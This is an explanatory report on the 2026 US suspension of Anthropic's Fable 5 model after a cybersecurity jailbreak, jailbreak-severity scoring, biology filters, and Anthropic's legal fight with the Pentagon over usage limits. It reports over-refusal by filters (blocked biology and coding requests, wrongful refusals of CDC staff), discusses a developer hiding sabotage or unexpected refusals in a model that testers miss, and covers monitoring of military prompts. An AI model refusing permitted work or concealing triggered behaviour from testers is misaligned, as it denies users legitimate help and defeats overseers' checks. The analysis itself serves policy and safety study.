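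Officials who learned on Thursday night that a new filter had failed could reasonably have wanted a pause to find out how badly. But Anthropic checked weaker models quickly and reported a first version of the result on the day of the shutdown, so a pause of a few days is much easier to defend than an 18-day one. Anthropic could also, at least technically, have used a narrower remedy by sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while it investigated and leaving the rest of Fable 5 running.

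### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export law lets the Commerce Department confidentially notify a single company that it needs an export licence. The law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

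Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question releases technology. The user sees the answer but not the model's weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the rules on releases to foreigners within the United States don't cover the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

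In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether the government had the power to impose them.

### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

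The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users soon complained of tighter limits on coding and of refusals on basic biology questions.

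The new filter probably prevents very little harm directly. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Anyone wanting that help could also download Kimi K2.7. The filter may still be useful as a wider safety margin against techniques that get more out of the model, and it helped to get the export controls lifted. But it interrupts programmers more often, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that the behaviour it blocks was hardly dangerous.

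The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It said it would report serious jailbreaks promptly, share its replacement safeguards for testing and provide computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

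Earlier government access may help, but a lack of access did not cause the June shutdown. The government had helped test Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic had told it about the release date several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company. The two sides had not agreed on which test results should delay a release or what should happen if someone found a jailbreak afterwards.

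### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Anthropic didn't publish scores for Amazon's technique when it announced the scale, but the public facts suggest something like these:

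| Criterion | What would earn a high score | What is known about Amazon's technique | Probable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do | Weaker models could do the same work | Low |
| Breadth | Works for many kinds of attack | Found several known flaws and produced one exploit | Low, on limited evidence |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try | Took several manual steps | Low to medium |
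| Discoverability | Already widely known | Researchers found it within days, but kept the method out of public view | Medium |

A technique with this profile would hardly justify withdrawing a model from all users. The breadth row is the most open to dispute, because a technique that works on one task may also work on others that nobody has tried.

The proposal does not specify how to combine the scores, and the method will matter a great deal. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A jailbreak that gives experts a major new ability but is narrow, awkward and obscure scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three criteria, for a total of 6. Another jailbreak works instantly for everyone on many tasks but unlocks nothing unavailable from other tools. It scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the others, for a total of 9, although it adds no danger. Multiplying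 the capability gain by the sum of the other scores would fix this, giving 9 for the dangerous jailbreak and 0 for the harmless one.

Capability gain also depends on what else is available. By November, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in some simulated attacks, so a jailbreak that would have rated as severe in June might have rated much lower. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, and it implies that Anthropic should relax filters on abilities that attackers can get elsewhere, which would spare defenders many refusals.

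A shared scale for jailbreak severity would have given Anthropic and the government something specific to argue about on 12 June, but it would have settled the argument only if both trusted whoever assigned the scores. Anthropic would be a poor choice because it loses customers whenever a jailbreak of its model is rated severe. Amazon would be too, because it invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models.

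### The biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It had found in testing that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and dangerous requests in biology can closely resemble beneficial ones. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

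According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the company had a more precise filter. Anthropic in effect staged the release by subject, blocking one and letting people use the model for everything else in the meantime.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules that define permitted and restricted content, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology questions triggered about 85% fewer fallbacks. People can now get Fable 5's help with understanding symptoms, interpreting lab results and studying biology, and clinicians can use it for more of their work. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, professional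 researchers and drug developers can't yet rely on Fable 5.

A fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. An invented example shows how two very different filters could both produce the 85% figure:

| | Old filter | New filter A | New filter B |
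|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests rerouted | 9,900 | 1,400 | 1,490 |
| Dangerous requests rerouted | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| All fallbacks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Dangerous requests let through | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Filter A is a clear improvement, while filter B might be a disaster. Anthropic could tell them apart by having independent testers run the same set of disguised dangerous requests through the old and new filters and publish the share each one catches. The requests could stay secret.

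The figure also leaves out how much value the user loses in each fallback. Someone asking about a cholesterol test may get an equally good answer from Opus 5, but a chemist designing a drug may get a much worse one. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Suppose that 400 of the 9,900 harmless requests in the example came from professional researchers, and that each of their fallbacks lost 50 times as much value as an everyday one. If filter A still reroutes all 400, it recovers only about 29% of the lost value, despite cutting fallbacks by 85%.

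Anthropic could measure this loss by answering a sample of the harmless requests that the filter blocked with both models, then asking experts to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each. This would miss people who had stopped asking. For example, a biologist whom the filter blocked repeatedly in June may have switched to another company's model and never benefited from the August update.

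Anthropic now vets professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program and gives approved users versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Researchers who pass the vetting can recover much of what they lost, but that doesn't make up for the months before the programme began, when they had no such option.

### The 2 June order and the process that followed

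Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), says he had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate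 the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The federal government's CAISI had already evaluated more than 40 models before their release, including some never released to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The new order focused on hacking and gave the NSA a central role. But the framework did not exist yet when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, and the department used export law instead.

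The process that followed looked much like licensing. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its new GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it limited them to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the next day. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

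The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. Such pressure is plausible, but there is still little evidence of it. OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks, and the company might have agreed to it without pressure.

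The framework remains secret. On 4 August, officials discussed a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House said it had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling", according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That gives the big companies an advantage, since small developers can't prepare for a threshold they have never seen. The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

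Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Secrecy about deadlines, grounds for refusal and ways to appeal is harder to justify. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether developers could share them with foreign governments during a review. So the United States now has a standing practice of reviewing the most capable models before release, but no public process that a developer could follow or challenge.

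The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, carry out independent assessments, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. This would add some time and cost, but the centres already have secure facilities and expert staff.

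Anthropic also wants firmer rules. Two days before the shutdown, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. While complying with the order, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such rules might cost Anthropic less than its rivals, since it already has the necessary staff and government contacts. But they would also make it easier to judge whether an official was acting on evidence or on a grudge. Senator Mark Warner raised the suspicion of a grudge in June, when the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models.

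*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that a law would also need to offer options short of a complete shutdown. California's motor vehicle department could take Waymo off the freeways and leave it on city streets. A comparable power over AI models would let officials order a company to reroute one category of requests for a fixed number of days. They could extend the order only if tests showed that the jailbreak enabled something weaker models could not do.

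## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who may limit how the military uses AI

When the US government stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, officials thought Anthropic's limits were too weak. In February, the government had punished the company for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

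### A limit that the supplier cannot enforce

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used versions called Claude Gov. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of two court cases, explains that these had fewer restrictions than the commercial model. The military could use them to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited the two uses later in dispute.

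On the military's systems, those prohibitions exist only in the contract. Once Anthropic has supplied a trained model, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If an analyst used Claude for something forbidden, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak or a whistleblower. It could then complain, sue or decline to supply the next model.

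Trained refusals are different because they stay in the model wherever it runs. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude wrongly refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A contract can't block a request, whether legitimate or harmful.

For two years the Pentagon accepted the contractual limits. It also gave Anthropic clearance to support top-secret work after an 18-month vetting process.

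### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts to buy AI, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

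Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models weaken the first reason but probably strengthen the second.

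Two episodes increased the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

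On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage by hostile suppliers, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military can't do without it.

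Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael, who had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

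More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers later told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. This restriction was much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

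### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. Anthropic had to bring separate challenges, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review decisions under the newer law.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
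| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both directives | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the procurement law. That law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who held a different post,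 wrote a four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic had a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later made its case to Hegseth and lost. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

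Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deception and subversion but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

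On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Supporters of a rehearing include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026). In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. Its earlier appeal against her March injunction was on hold in August, pending the D.C. Circuit's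 decision.

### Could Anthropic sabotage its own model?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that the company could hide something in the next version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. The D.C. Circuit gave this point less weight, because the military needs new versions and Anthropic's training shapes each one.

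The Pentagon's worry has some basis. If its testers tried 3,000 realistic scenarios and Claude never refused unexpectedly, the refusal rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 under the rule of three. A developer that wanted to hide a behaviour could also make it appear only in situations that testers were unlikely to try. Refusals can be dangerous even without sabotage. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

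But every supplier of advanced AI poses this problem. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. An "all lawful uses" clause would not change what a model has learned, and a company willing to sabotage its product could sign the clause and do it anyway. The government's remaining argument was about trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

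### Punishment or procurement

Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, but they disagreed about whether those arguments led to the designation. The government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without consequence until it refused the contract term. Lin noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the limits for two years and first mentioned a supply-chain risk after newspapers reported the disagreement.

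There seems to be no comparable company that refused the term quietly, or that criticised the Pentagon in public but signed, so the best available evidence of the government's motive is the breadth of its response. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it can't easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, an order the government admitted had no legal basis, or why Trump's directive covered agencies with no role in defence. The wider measures therefore look like punishment for Anthropic's public criticism, while the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld could plausibly have happened without that criticism.

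Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and neither required the Pentagon to accept them. They also did not have to decide what a court could do if the military agreed to such a limit and secretly broke it. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a supplier will be able to keep its limits only as long as the secretary accepts them.

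### Elected officials, suppliers or legislators

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April order that authority over military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Separate prohibitions from every supplier would also be impractical, because an officer planning an operation would have to know which company's rules applied to each tool. Someone would also have to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers to do so during a battle.

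NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would hardly have burdened the Pentagon or changed what it did. They would have mattered most if a later secretary had different intentions.

Anthropic's argument is strongest on reliability, because the company has studied how its models fail. Suppose a targeting system checks 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would select 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones as targets. A person who reviewed each target might catch many of the mistakes, but an autonomous weapon would attack all 198 vehicles. A manufacturer that knew its product made such errors would have good reason not to sell it for use in autonomous weapons. Anthropic also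 didn't claim a right to stop the military from buying elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

However, a refusal may protect nobody if another company will do the work. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its government business, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

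Unlike Anthropic's contract, a technical layer could in principle block a forbidden request on a network the supplier can't see. But it could also wrongly block a lawful request and interrupt an operation, which would make the danger the Pentagon feared from Anthropic real. Much would depend on who could change the layer's settings. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so they evidently shared its concerns.

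Unlike a contract, a law could bind every supplier at once and would not lapse when the Pentagon changed supplier. Congress could define mass surveillance, specify which attacks need a human decision and require records that inspectors can check. But legislators are slow and depend on what officials tell them. Hegseth's letters to Congress, for example, left out the one discussion the committees needed to judge whether the designation was necessary.

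Surveillance seems particularly suited to legislation because the dispute is about Americans' rights more than Claude's abilities. A supplier has a better claim to set limits based on its product's faults, at least until someone shows they are gone. Lawfare, a legal publication, took a similarly mixed view in an early analysis. It thought the government had genuine concerns about relying on Anthropic as a supplier, but that Hegseth's actions went beyond what the law allowed.

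Legislators could use opinion polls to learn whom the public trusts to set these limits, but the answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question. Many people might agree both that a private company should not tell the military how to fight and that a company should be free to refuse to build weapons that kill without a human decision. Asking one question instead of the other could easily change the result by more than the margin of error, which is about three percentage points for a random sample of 1,000 adults. A fair poll would name the specific military use and include Congress among the possible answers, along with the president, military leaders and the company.

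### How to measure a limit on secret use

Anthropic could not have known whether its limits were working, because it could not see how the military used Claude. For the same reason, the lack of reported breaches shows very little. An inspector with security clearance could learn more by reading the prompts, but a simple random sample would be inefficient. If 1 prompt in 100,000 broke the rules, an inspector who read 1,000 would have a 99% chance of missing every violation. By the rule of three, the inspector would need to read about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

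The risk scores that Claude Gov already records could make this manageable. If nine-tenths of the violations were in the highest-scoring 1% of prompts, the inspector would need to read only about 3,300 of those prompts. The inspector could then publish the number of violations without revealing any operation. Some violations would still be hard to recognise, because a request to summarise phone records looks much the same whether it concerns one suspect or is part of a programme covering a whole city. So the inspector would also need to know which programme each request served.

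A count of violations would show whether the military obeyed the limit, but not whether the limit changed what it did. If the Pentagon never wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance, it would have avoided that use without any contract. Because the Pentagon switched to suppliers that accept all lawful uses, an inspector could make a rough comparison by checking whether surveillance of Americans or autonomous targeting increased after Claude's removal. An increase would not prove that the limit had been restraining those uses, because the models were also improving and the country was at war. But if planning records showed that officials had rejected a task because Anthropic's terms prohibited it, and the new systems later did that task, that would be fairly direct evidence that the limit had worked.
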